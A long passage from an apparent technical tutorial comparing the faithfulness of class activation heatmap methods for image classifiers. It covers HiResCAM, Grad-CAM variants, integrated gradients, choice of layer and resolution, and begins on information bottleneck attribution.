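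Like CAM, the proof applies only when the score is a weighted sum of the activations, so it doesn't cover VGG-16. For example, the unit from the previous section adds the means of the windows and tarmac maps, subtracts 1.5 and applies a ReLU. When both means are 1, it outputs 0.5, but HiResCAM assigns each map a total of 1, so the heatmap adds up to 2.

Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for such networks or for earlier layers, and they knew of no gradient-based method with one for every architecture. For sensitive uses, they recommend choosing the network to suit the explanation, with CAM for a network that uses global average pooling or HiResCAM for one with a single fully connected layer. When applied to the input pixels, HiResCAM becomes the older method Gradient × Input, whose maps are too noisy to distinguish one class from another.

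HiResCAM gives the same heatmap as CAM and Grad-CAM at the layer that feeds the pooling in a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, because the gradients within each feature map are all equal. Draelos and Carin therefore had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling to compare the methods.

On the 1,449 validation photographs of PASCAL VOC 2012, they measured how far each heatmap was from the cells' exact shares of the score. On the ResNet-34 variant, Grad-CAM's mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, which follows from the proof and so is not separate evidence for it.

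### Why people prefer the less faithful map

The crowd workers who found Grad-CAM's train maps more focused on the train were part of a larger comparison. Draelos and Carin showed workers the two heatmaps side by side, without naming the methods, for each of 250 pairs of a photograph and a class. They asked which heatmap was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object. Five people answered each question, for a total of 3,750 answers.

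Workers chose Grad-CAM over HiResCAM more often as the smoother map for all 20 classes, as the more focused map for 18 and as the bigger map for 16. For dogs, they chose the Grad-CAM map as bigger in 71 percent of answers and the HiResCAM map in 14 percent. Potted plants were the clearest exception, as workers chose the HiResCAM map as bigger in 68 percent of answers. In one example, Grad-CAM highlighted only the plant, while HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the picture.

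Grad-CAM's larger patches also cover objects slightly better. On the ResNet-34 variant, its mean intersection over union with the marked outlines was 31.8 percent, against 29.1 percent for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging gives too much weight to a few feature maps that happen to cover more of the object.

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off more generally. ReLU networks can react sharply to individual pixels, which makes raw gradients noisy. Grad-CAM produces a smoother heatmap, but in effect it explains a simplified substitute for the network.

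Draelos and Carin computed Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. In their examples of two lung findings, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while the smooth Grad-CAM maps highlighted the heart and the body wall. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might reject the network for a mistake it hadn't made.

### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

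Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested a range of heatmap methods on a network that could not use the bottom of the image. They removed VGG-16's last max pooling layer, which left a final grid of 14 by 14 cells, and fixed at zero every weight connecting the lower nine rows of that grid to the first fully connected layer. The classifier could then use only the top five rows. The receptive fields of those rows extend further down the image, but the bottom 54 of its 224 pixel rows, or 24 percent, cannot affect any class score.

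They trained this network on ImageNet. It classified 66.5 percent of the validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5 percent for the same network without the block, so it was still a reasonable classifier.

They then made two sets of 100 test pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind strip. They made one set by splicing the bottom of one ImageNet photograph under the top of another, and the other by using the image generator DALL·E 3 to draw one animal stacked on another.

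Their measure is the square root of the sum of squared heatmap values in the blind strip, divided by the same quantity for the whole map and multiplied by 100. A faithful map scores 0, while an evenly bright map would score 49, because the strip covers 24 percent of the image and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49.

| Method | Spliced photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
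| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method except HiResCAM highlighted the blind strip. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM set their weights by running the network on altered inputs instead of using gradients, but this didn't help because they still apply one weight to a whole feature map. If a feature map responds to fur and fur in the upper animal raises the score, the heatmap also highlights the fur in the blind strip.

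A score of 22.7 corresponds to about 5 percent of the heatmap's squared brightness, so the scores can seem worse than they are. Results also varied considerably between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on the spliced set. Highlighting the lower animal is useful to someone who only wants to find every animal in the picture, but any brightness there is an error if the heatmap is meant to explain this network's score.

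Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simpler network: one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer whose weights for the lower half of the grid are zero. All its other weights are random, as they are before training. If the network has V filters and V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at a cell is at least

((V − 20)/√V) × √(h′w′/16π) × (τ²/hw) × ‖m‖

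Here h and w are the height and width of the feature maps before pooling, h′ and w′ are those after pooling, τ is the standard deviation of the random weights, and ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values in the patch under the cell. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, even in the half of the image that the network cannot use.

The theorem is weaker evidence than the experiment because it assumes random weights. Positive and negative weights are then equally likely, so a cell's value before Grad-CAM's final ReLU is zero on average. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which makes the average positive everywhere. Training could correct this, but the experiment on the trained VGG shows that it doesn't.

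HiResCAM's score of 0.0 needs no proof about the later layers, because a cell that cannot affect the class score has a gradient of zero in any network. But HiResCAM made the opposite mistake of leaving out pixels that do affect the score. The lower nine rows of the grid have zero gradients, so the enlarged heatmap was blank over the bottom 61 percent of the photograph, although only the bottom 24 percent could not affect the score. The pixels in between affect it through the wide receptive fields of the upper cells.

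### When the gradient is zero but the feature matters

HiResCAM still relies on gradients, and a gradient can be zero for a feature on which the output depends entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single activation a:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a)

As a rises from 0 to 1, y rises from 0 to 1. Above that, y saturates, meaning it stays at 1. At a = 2, a small change in a has no effect on y, so the gradient is zero, and both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM assign the feature no importance. But removing the feature by setting a to 0 would reduce y from 1 to 0.

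If the heatmap explains the class score and not the probability, saturation cannot affect the last feature maps of a network whose classifier is a single linear layer, because the gradients there are fixed weights. Saturation can affect VGG-16, which has two ReLU layers between the last feature maps and the score. It can also affect the earlier layers of any ReLU network.

Integrated gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. For the activation above, with a baseline of 0, the range from 0 to 2 can be split into four equal steps. At their midpoints, 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance from the baseline, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in y.

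For an input x with many values and a baseline x′, the attribution of value i is:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice, programs approximate the integral by averaging over 20 to 300 points, each of which needs its own gradient computation.

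Path averaging also handles features that can substitute for each other. Let y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), with a and b both 1. Both gradients are zero at this point, and removing either feature alone leaves y at 1. Along the path from zero, both gradients are 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each feature receives 0.5.

Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to Grad-CAM in *Integrated Grad-CAM*. They fade the photograph in from black in equal steps, compute a Grad-CAM-style map at each step and average the maps. For each map, they multiply the gradients by the difference between the feature maps at that step and those for the black image.

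Integrated Grad-CAM improved slightly on Grad-CAM. Sattarzadeh and colleagues kept only the 15 percent of each photograph's pixels that were brightest in the heatmap and measured how much the network's confidence dropped. The drop was 49.5 percent with Grad-CAM and 48.0 percent with Integrated Grad-CAM on VGG-16, and 35.8 and 34.5 percent on a ResNet-50. Integrated Grad-CAM with 20 steps took 54.8 milliseconds to produce a map for the ResNet-50, compared with 11.3 for Grad-CAM.

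Their formula also doesn't preserve completeness. If the feature map is the single activation a and the baseline is 0, the method multiplies each gradient by the activation reached so far rather than by the full distance of 2. The result is 0.25, which is more than zero but well short of the full change of 1.

### Expected Grad-CAM and completeness

Integrated gradients follows a path from a baseline image to the input, and any feature with the same value at both ends gets no credit. If the baseline is black, black pixels get no credit even when the object is a black locomotive. *Expected Grad-CAM* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024) avoids depending on one baseline by averaging over many, drawn from a collection of real images.

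To compute the weight of a feature map, the method repeats the following steps n times.

1. Draw an image x′ from the collection and a random number t between 0 and 1.
2. Blend it with the photograph x to get x′ + t(x − x′), and add random noise to smooth the result.
3. Compute the gradient of the class score at every cell of the feature map for this blend.
4. Multiply each gradient by the activation that the network gives at that cell for the difference x − x′.

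Leaving out the smoothing factor, the weight is:

wₖ = (1/n) Σₛ mean over cells of [ Dₖₛ(i, j) × gₖₛ(i, j) ]

Here gₖₛ is the gradient in draw s and Dₖₛ is the activation for the difference between the two images. The remaining steps are the same as in Grad-CAM. The method needs one backward pass for each draw.

The argument for the method concerns infidelity, a measure of how badly a map predicts the effect of changing the input. If a change I is subtracted from the input x, the output F falls by F(x) − F(x − I). The fall predicted from the attribution φ is the sum of I × φ over all the input's values. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual falls over many such changes.

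The saturated activation shows how completeness relates to infidelity. Suppose a = 2 and the change I is equally likely to be 2, which lowers a to 0, or 0.5, which lowers it to 1.5. Then y falls by 1 in the first case and by 0 in the second. The plain gradient, φ = 0, predicts no fall in either case, so its infidelity is (1² + 0²)/2 = 0.5.

Integrated gradients give an average gradient of 0.5 for the path from 0 and of 0 for the path from 1.5. Because they are complete, these averages predict their own falls exactly: 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 × 0 = 0. An ordinary least-squares fit then combines them into the single best value for both changes:

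φ = (2² × 0.5 + 0.5² × 0) / (2² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.47

This reduces the infidelity to about 0.03. No single number can bring it to zero, because y doesn't fall in proportion to the change. If the separate attributions were not complete, the formula would fit φ to wrong predictions of how much y falls.

*Not All CAMs Are Complete* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2026) proves that completeness is necessary and sufficient for weights to minimise infidelity. Variants based on SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the photograph, are therefore suboptimal. With the saturated activation from earlier, for example, every gradient in the average is zero if the noise moves *a* only between 1.7 and 2.3.

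Haddad (2025), in *Soft Local Completeness*, argues that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. Several well-regarded methods lack it but still do well in tests of faithfulness, and rescaling can make almost any heatmap add up to the score. The first example in this section supports the claim that completeness is not sufficient, because the Grad-CAM map added up to the score but highlighted the wrong cell.

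The two claims are compatible. Buono and colleagues' proof is about infidelity, a measure whose value depends on the changes someone chooses to test, while Haddad discusses completeness as a check on a heatmap's total. A correct total for a single baseline is weak evidence about individual regions, but a heatmap is much less likely to predict the effects of many different changes by accident.

In the 2024 experiments on VGG-16, Expected Grad-CAM had the lowest infidelity, 4.99, compared with 8.12 for Grad-CAM and 8.92 for Integrated Grad-CAM. The method was designed to do well on infidelity, so this result is stronger evidence that the design works than that the method is faithful in general. HiResCAM came second with 5.73, using a single backward pass. The table of results may not be fully reliable, because Integrated Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM have identical values on seven of its eight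 measures, which looks like a copying error.

Judging by the 2024 formula, Expected Grad-CAM also keeps the fault that HiResCAM removes, because it still applies one weight to a whole feature map. With an all-zero baseline and no smoothing, the example with activations 2, 0, 0 and 4 gives a weight of (2 × 3 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.5 and a map of 3, 0, 0, 6. The brightest cell is still the one that doesn't affect the layer's output.

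Path averaging and cell-by-cell multiplication can be combined. The completeness result holds for any function with gradients almost everywhere, including the part of a network from the last feature maps to the score. We can therefore apply integrated gradients to the feature maps, starting from all zeros, and keep a separate value for each cell. For the unit to which HiResCAM assigned 2 points, the gradients are zero for the first three quarters of the path and positive for the last quarter. Each feature map receives 0.25, and the total is the correct 0.5.

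### Other ways to set the weights

The five best-known alternatives to Grad-CAM's average gradient also give each feature map a single weight. In the table, S is the class score and the sums run over the cells of feature map k.

| Method | Weight of feature map k | Cost of one heatmap | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | Σ αₖ × ReLU(gₖ), where αₖ = 1/(2 + gₖ × ΣAₖ) | One forward and one backward pass | Cover whole objects and several objects of one class |
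| XGrad-CAM | Σ (gₖ × Aₖ) / ΣAₖ | One forward and one backward pass | Bring the map's total closer to the score |
| Score-CAM | Softmax, over all feature maps, of the score for the image masked by map k | One forward pass per feature map | Avoid gradients |
| Ablation-CAM | (S − score with map k set to zero) / S | One pass through the later layers per feature map | Avoid gradients |
| Eigen-CAM | Entry k of the first principal component of the feature maps | One forward pass and a matrix decomposition | Show the dominant pattern without choosing a class |

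*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) starts from an imagined photograph that activates 15, 4 and 2 cells in three feature maps of 80 cells each. Every active cell has an activation and a gradient of 1. Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller patches fade, although each may be a separate dog. The formula in the table gives weights of 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5, which are much closer together.

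This correction usually has little effect on a real network. Lerma and Lucas computed the α values for 10,000 photographs on VGG-16 in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022). The term added to 2 in the denominator was usually tiny, so nearly all the values were close to 1/2. The weight is then half the sum of the positive gradients, and the ratio in the imagined photograph would again be 15 to 4 to 2. When the denominator was close to zero, α took extreme values, down to about −1.4 million. Lerma and Lucas could find no justification for these values.

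They also found errors in the derivation of the formula. It has only one equation per class to determine thousands of α values, and it treats these values as constants although they depend on the activations. They conclude that the improvement over Grad-CAM comes from leaving out negative gradients. Some published programs called Grad-CAM already leave them out, so two programs with that name can draw different maps.

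Leaving out negative gradients means the weights are almost never negative, so hardly any feature map can count against the class, and more of the image lights up. This probably explains why Grad-CAM++ put more brightness in the blind strip than Grad-CAM did. Grad-CAM++ also did worse in the test by Sattarzadeh and colleagues that kept only the brightest pixels, where VGG-16's confidence fell by 60.6 percent with Grad-CAM++ and 49.5 percent with Grad-CAM.

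XGrad-CAM also averages the gradients, but it gives more weight to cells with larger activations. The resulting weight times the sum of the map's activations equals Σ (gₖ × Aₖ), the total that HiResCAM assigns to that map. XGrad-CAM spreads this total over the cells in proportion to their activations, whether or not the classifier used those cells. In the example with activations 2, 0, 0 and 4, its weight is 6/6 = 1 and its heatmap is the same as Grad-CAM's.

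Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the photograph, scales it to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the photograph by it. It then runs the network on the masked photograph and gives the feature map a high weight if the class score stays high. A softmax over these scores makes every weight positive, so Score-CAM cannot show evidence against a class either. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 feature maps, so Score-CAM needs 512 extra runs of the network.

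Ablation-CAM removes the feature maps one at a time and measures how much the score falls. This detects the saturated activation a, since setting it to zero takes y from 1 to 0, but misses the pair a and b, because either one can replace the other.

Opti-CAM, which also appeared in the blind-strip experiment, searches for the weights that give the highest class score when the resulting heatmap is used to mask the photograph.

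Eigen-CAM finds the combination of feature maps that accounts for most of the activity in the grid. It uses neither the class score nor the layers that compute it, so its heatmaps for "train" and "bus" are identical. It also can't detect the blocked weights in the masked VGG, and its score of 51.7 was slightly above that of an evenly bright map.

### Matching the method to the network

For ResNets, DenseNets and other networks with global average pooling and one linear layer, the plain CAM is exact at the layer that feeds the pooling, so changing the weights there can only make the map less accurate. Grad-CAM++ drops the feature maps with negative weights. Ablation-CAM counts activations twice, because removing feature map k lowers the score by wₖ times the map's mean, and the method then multiplies this drop by the map again. It also needs 2,048 partial runs on a ResNet-50.

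HiResCAM is the right choice for a network with one fully connected layer and no pooling, since it takes the same amount of computation as Grad-CAM and is proven to highlight only locations the network used for its prediction.

No method is both fast and exact for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16 and AlexNet. HiResCAM doesn't highlight cells that cannot affect the score, but it can miss saturated features. Integrated gradients, computed on the feature maps and kept separate for each cell, avoid highlighting those cells and also account for saturated features, but they require 20 or more backward passes. Their result also depends on the baseline, and an all-zero grid may be unlike anything the later layers received in training.

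Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM work when a program can read and change a network's activations but cannot compute gradients, for example after deployment. Eshghi and colleagues caution that such gradient-free methods often need more computation or depend on the design of the masks. The blind-strip results also show that running the real network many times doesn't make a heatmap faithful if each feature map still gets only one weight.

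## Choosing a layer and dealing with coarse resolution

With the right weights, a heatmap can show how much each cell of the feature maps contributed to the class score. The cells also have to be matched to pixels in the photograph, and many heatmaps get this wrong because each cell covers a large square of the image and responds to pixels well outside it.

### Grid size and interpolation

In a photograph 224 pixels square, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid is 32 pixels wide, and each cell of a 14 by 14 grid is 16 pixels wide. ResNet-50's last grid is 7 by 7, so the enlarged heatmap spreads each value over about a thousand pixels.

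Programs usually enlarge the map with bilinear interpolation, which makes the values change steadily from the centre of one cell to the centre of the next. Suppose three neighbouring cells in a 7 by 7 grid have values 0, 1 and 0, with centres at pixels 16, 48 and 80. The enlarged map falls from 1 at pixel 48 to 0.5 at pixel 64 and 0 at pixel 80. The one bright cell becomes a patch 64 pixels wide, and its smooth edge comes from the interpolation rather than from the outline of anything in the photograph.

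This limits how small an object a map can locate. If a program draws a box around everything above 20 percent of the maximum, a single bright cell gives a box about 51 pixels wide on the 7 by 7 grid and 26 pixels wide on the 14 by 14 grid. For an object 30 pixels wide in the middle of the box, the intersection over union is about 0.34 on the coarser grid and 0.73 on the finer one, so only the finer grid would pass the usual threshold of 0.5. Maps can also miss thin objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues used 14 by 14 Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects, the maps missed some very thin bicycles, which they suggest was because of the coarse grid.

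Two people can also get different grids from the same network and both caption their results "Grad-CAM on VGG-16". Selvaraju and colleagues read VGG-16 at its last convolutional layer, where the grid is 14 by 14. The *Introduction* in the documentation for pytorch-grad-cam, a popular software library, instead suggests the last item in the convolutional part of VGG, which is a max pooling layer with a 7 by 7 grid.

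The library also offers two kinds of smoothing "to get nice looking CAMs". One combines maps from flipped, brightened and darkened copies of the photograph. This centres the map better on the object and takes six times as long. The smoothed map may be more convincing, but its cells are the same size.

### What a finer grid gained in 2015

Zhou and colleagues found that CAM located objects better when the last grid was finer. They compared their rebuilt GoogLeNet, which had a 14 by 14 grid, with the original, which had a 7 by 7 grid. The original already had global average pooling, so they could compute its CAM directly. The last column of the table is the share of photographs with both a correct class and a correct box, divided by the share with a correct class.

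| Network | Grid | Correct class not in top five | Top-5 localisation error | Good box when class was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, original | 7 × 7 | 11.3% | 49.34% | 57% |
| GoogLeNet, rebuilt | 14 × 14 | 13.2% | 43.00% | 66% |
| VGG, rebuilt | 14 × 14 | 12.2% | 45.14% | 62% |
| AlexNet, rebuilt | 13 × 13 | 26.3% | 52.16% | 65% |

The rebuilt GoogLeNet was a slightly worse classifier but located objects considerably better. AlexNet was by far the weakest classifier of the four, but when it got the class right, its bounding boxes were better than the original GoogLeNet's. Zhou and colleagues believe that the 7 by 7 grid limited how well the original located objects.

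That is plausible, but the rebuilt network had different late layers and further training as well as a different grid. Removing late layers reduces how much of the photograph each cell responds to, which could improve the boxes by itself.

### Cells respond to more than the pixels beneath them

A cell's receptive field grows with every filter larger than one cell. On a grid whose cells are 16 pixels apart, a three-by-three filter reaches one cell further on each side, which adds 32 pixels to the width of the field. VGG-16 has three such layers at the end, which account for 96 of the 196 pixels in the width of its final receptive field. By the same arithmetic, the field of a cell in ResNet-101's last grid is roughly 1,000 pixels wide, more than four times the width of the photograph, so every cell could in principle respond to every pixel.

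The receptive field is only an upper limit, and a cell may depend mostly on a small part of it. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) tries to identify which pixels matter to a single cell.

1. Choose one cell of the 7 by 7 grid and add up the absolute values of its activations across all the feature maps.
2. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to every pixel of the photograph.
3. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces the sum, with the most sensitive pixel changing by 1/255 of the brightness range.
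4. Repeat this 500 times, pushing the cell's activations towards zero.
5. Subtract the original photograph from the altered one, ignore the signs, and blur the result. The brightest places are the ones that changed most.

Zhang and Günther applied this to a ResNet-101 and a photograph of a bear. Some cells depended on a small part of the animal, such as its head or an ear, and others on much of its body and the background. They also tested three face recognition networks on a photograph of a face in profile. In the shallowest network, which had 34 layers, each cell corresponded to a fairly fixed local area. In the 50-layer and 101-layer networks, cells in the top row depended on the centre of the face. They conclude that enlarging a CAM to the size of the photograph is unreliable in deep networks.

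The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a bright cell always points to the pixels beneath it. The blur has a standard deviation of 7.7 pixels, too small to move a cell's evidence from the top of a face to the middle. However, the results are pictures made from very few photographs. Zhang and Günther give no figure for how much of a cell's evidence lies outside its own square, so their results don't show how misleading a typical heatmap is.

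Their method finds pixels that can be changed to suppress a cell, but these aren't necessarily the pixels that activated it, which are the ones that matter for CAM. After 500 steps the altered image may be far from the original, and a new pattern in the background could suppress the cell even if the background had contributed little before. When they tested different numbers of steps on maps of whole objects, going beyond 300 mainly brightened the background. The method also counts all of a cell's activations equally, including those with no weight for the class.

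Zhang and Günther also use the procedure to make pixel-level heatmaps, by lowering the class score instead of one cell's activations. They compared these with Grad-CAM on 5,000 ImageNet photographs by removing each map's highest-ranked pixels and scoring the damage to the prediction, where higher is better. FAME scored higher with 10 percent of the pixels removed (0.43 against 0.27), but Grad-CAM was slightly ahead with half removed (2.26 against 2.17). FAME thus seems better at finding a few sensitive pixels than at ranking larger regions. It is also slower, taking 2,116 seconds for 700 pairs of faces, compared with 366 for Grad-CAM.

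### Moving to an earlier layer

Reading the map from an earlier layer gives smaller cells with narrower receptive fields, which addresses both problems, but with Grad-CAM it usually makes the map worse. Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for "tiger cat" at successive layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, and the maps located the cat less accurately the closer the layer was to the input. In a 200-layer ResNet, the map changed little between most neighbouring layers but a lot wherever the grid size changed, and in the earlier stages it no longer found the animal. They explain that early layers respond to local features, which mean little for the class until later layers combine them.

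Other researchers attribute more of the problem to Grad-CAM's weights. According to *Relevance-CAM* (2021), intermediate layers do extract class-specific features, but weighting those features by gradients makes the maps noisy. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) also reports that early feature maps contain finer object detail but more noise.

Averaging the gradients can erase evidence, as it did for the parallel lines that raised the "train" score at the bottom of a photograph and lowered it at the top. This is more likely in early layers, where a feature map responds to simple patterns that appear on many different things. In late layers, a feature map more often responds to one kind of object, so giving the whole map a single weight loses less evidence.

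How well Grad-CAM locates things also depends on the kind of image. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, tested heatmaps on about 45,000 brain scans. They trained three-dimensional ResNet-50s to predict measurements such as the thickness of one small fold of the brain, after adjusting each measurement so that only that structure could predict it. Removing the structure from the scans made the predictions almost useless, which confirmed that the signal came from there. Grad-CAM's maps were often diffuse and missed the structure.

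The same Grad-CAM code did well on ImageNet, and Siegel and colleagues conclude that methods developed on photographs of distinct objects don't carry over to brain scans. SmoothGrad, which works on the input rather than on a coarse grid, located the structures consistently. If their networks kept a ResNet's usual pooling and the maps came from the layer just before it, Grad-CAM's cell values would have been exact until it applied its final ReLU. The failure would then come from matching cells to tissue or from discarding the negative values, rather than from the weights.

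### LayerCAM and other fine-grained weights

In 2021 Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, proposed a way to get usable maps from early layers. LayerCAM gives each cell its own weight, as HiResCAM does, but it keeps only the positive gradients:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ ReLU(gₖ(i, j)) × Aₖ(i, j) )

In the parallel lines example, the gradient is 2 at the bottom and −2 at the top, so LayerCAM gives the bottom cell 2 × 3 = 6 and the top cell 0. Jiang and colleagues compute LayerCAM maps at several layers, from coarse to fine, and merge them into one.

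LayerCAM applies a ReLU before the sum, which discards evidence against the class, so it can highlight a cell whose net effect is to lower the score. This makes it worse than CAM on the last grid of a ResNet, where CAM is exact. Merging maps from several layers also hides which layer made a region bright.

Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, measured how much these maps deteriorate at layers closer to the input. They argue that LayerCAM becomes noisy in deep networks because the gradients at early layers vary erratically from one position to the next. Their method, FG-CAM, starts at the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM works best, and passes the result back one layer at a time. At each step, it divides each cell's value among the cells that fed into it, in proportion to their positive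 contributions. For example, if a cell with a value of 6 received 2 from one cell and 1 from another, FG-CAM gives them 4 and 2.

The methods were tested on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a VGG-16 network. For each map, the half of the pixels with the highest values was kept and the rest were blurred. The score was the percentage by which the probability of the class then fell, with any rise counted as zero, so a lower score is better.

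| Grid | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | LayerCAM | FG-CAM from Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 | 44.5% | 32.6% | 24.3% | 18.7% |
| 28 × 28 | 72.9% | 51.2% | 27.3% | 19.6% |
| 56 × 56 | 83.8% | 57.1% | 30.8% | 19.7% |

Grad-CAM is close to useless on the finest grid, while LayerCAM gets only moderately worse. FG-CAM hardly changes, which supports the view that poor weights do more harm than poor features in early layers. But the test keeps half of each photograph, so a map can do well by covering the right area even if its fine details are wrong. FG-CAM also ignores negative contributions when it passes values back, and it carries over any error in the original Grad-CAM map.

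### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues added fine detail in a different way, by combining the Grad-CAM map with a pixel-level image from an older method called guided backpropagation. That method backpropagates the class score to the pixels, but at every ReLU it passes on a gradient only if both the gradient and the activation are positive. This produces a sharp image of edges and textures. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiplies the two images pixel by pixel.

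In a photograph of a tiger cat beside a dog, guided backpropagation might give 0.8 both to a stripe on the cat and to the edge of the dog's ear. If the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" is 0.9 at the stripe and 0.05 at the ear, multiplying the two maps gives 0.72 and 0.04, so the stripe stays visible and the ear almost disappears.

However, the class information comes only from the coarse map. Selvaraju and colleagues note that guided backpropagation produces nearly identical images for different classes. A sharp stripe in the finished picture therefore shows only that the stripe lies in a region Grad-CAM highlighted, not that it raised the "tiger cat" score. Randomising some of the network's weights also has little effect on Guided Grad-CAM's output.

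The detail does help people to some extent. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 crowd workers maps of photographs that contained two kinds of object and asked which kind each map depicted, so guessing would be right half the time. The workers were right 61 percent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44 percent with guided backpropagation alone. The detail made little difference to faithfulness, which the researchers tested by covering patches of 2,510 photographs and recording how the score changed. The maps' rank correlation with these changes was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM.

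### Sharpening with a segmentation model

A map can also get sharper edges from a separate model that can outline objects. In *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2021) multiplied maps from early and late layers, so that fine edges remained only where the late map was also bright. They then added a segmentation model that outlines objects without naming their class. More recent methods use the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which can outline almost any object in a photograph, or DINO, a network trained without labels, whose features group similar parts of an image.

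The resulting outlines can be excellent, but they come partly from a segmentation model that played no part in the prediction. For the classifier that recognises trains by their tracks, the heatmap may be brightest over the rails and spill onto the bottom of the locomotive. If the segmentation model outlines the locomotive but not the track, fitting the heatmap to the nearest outline highlights the whole locomotive and leaves the rails dark. The new map then looks like evidence that the classifier relies on the locomotive, although the original map showed that it relied on the rails.

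Eshghi and colleagues list this mixing of evidence from different sources as a recurring weakness of such methods, along with biases from the outside model's training. They also warn that higher resolution can amplify noise when a method is poor at picking out the class. These problems may not matter much when drawing outlines to train another model, but the map before sharpening is the one to keep for explaining a classifier.

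### A procedure for choosing a layer

1. Start with the feature maps that feed the global average pooling or, if there is none, the first fully connected layer. For a ResNet-18 or ResNet-50, pytorch-grad-cam suggests the output of the last block, which is the right place. IBA normally uses an earlier layer, so its map and a Grad-CAM map may have different grids.
2. Print the height and width of the feature maps, and divide the size of the photograph by them to get the size of a cell. This also reveals whether the program has chosen a pooling layer by mistake.
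3. Decide whether the question needs finer detail. A 7 by 7 grid may be enough to tell a locomotive from the sky, but not to tell a wheel from the rail beneath it.
4. If it does, compute a second map one grid size earlier, using HiResCAM or LayerCAM rather than Grad-CAM. Show it separately. pytorch-grad-cam can average the maps from several layers for users who are unsure which is best, but the average hides any disagreement between them.
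5. Choose the layer on a separate set of photographs, by covering highlighted regions and measuring the change in the score. Choosing the best-looking layer for each photograph favours maps that match what the viewer already expects.
6. Print the original grid, with its cells as plain squares, beside the enlarged map. The caption should name the network, the layer, the grid size and the method of enlargement, for example "ResNet-50, output of the last block, 7 by 7 cells of 32 pixels, bilinear interpolation". If a program merged several layers or used a segmentation model, the caption should say that as well.
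7. Test any claim about a detail smaller than a cell by editing the photograph. To find out whether the network used the wheel or the rail, paint out each one in turn and compare the scores.

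## Computing an information bottleneck attribution map

Grad-CAM measures how fast the class score changes when an activation changes slightly. IBA makes a much larger change by replacing activations with noise, and measures how much of the original signal must remain at each location for the network to predict the class. In the terms of the survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), the map shows how much information flows through a bottleneck to an output.

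This lets IBA detect the saturated activation a = 2 in y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), which Grad-CAM misses. If noise replaces a with values scattered around 0, y usually falls well below 1, so IBA has to let some of the signal through.

### Mutual information and the bottleneck

The idea comes from *The information bottleneck method* by Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999). They looked for a short code that represents a signal while keeping as much information as possible about something else. For example, a code for recognising trains in photographs could keep the rails and drop the colour of the sky.

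Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half the photographs in a collection show trains and half show ferries. Before you look at a photograph, your uncertainty about which it shows is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If every train photograph and no ferry photograph contains rails, knowing whether a photograph contains rails removes all of that uncertainty. If three quarters of the train photographs and one quarter of the ferry photographs contain rails, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain on average, so the mutual information is 0.19 bits.

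Write Y for the class, Z for the code and H for uncertainty, or entropy. (Z no longer stands for the number of cells.) Then:

I[Y; Z] = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

If X is the photograph, the best code is the one that maximises:

I[Y; Z] − β × I[X; Z]

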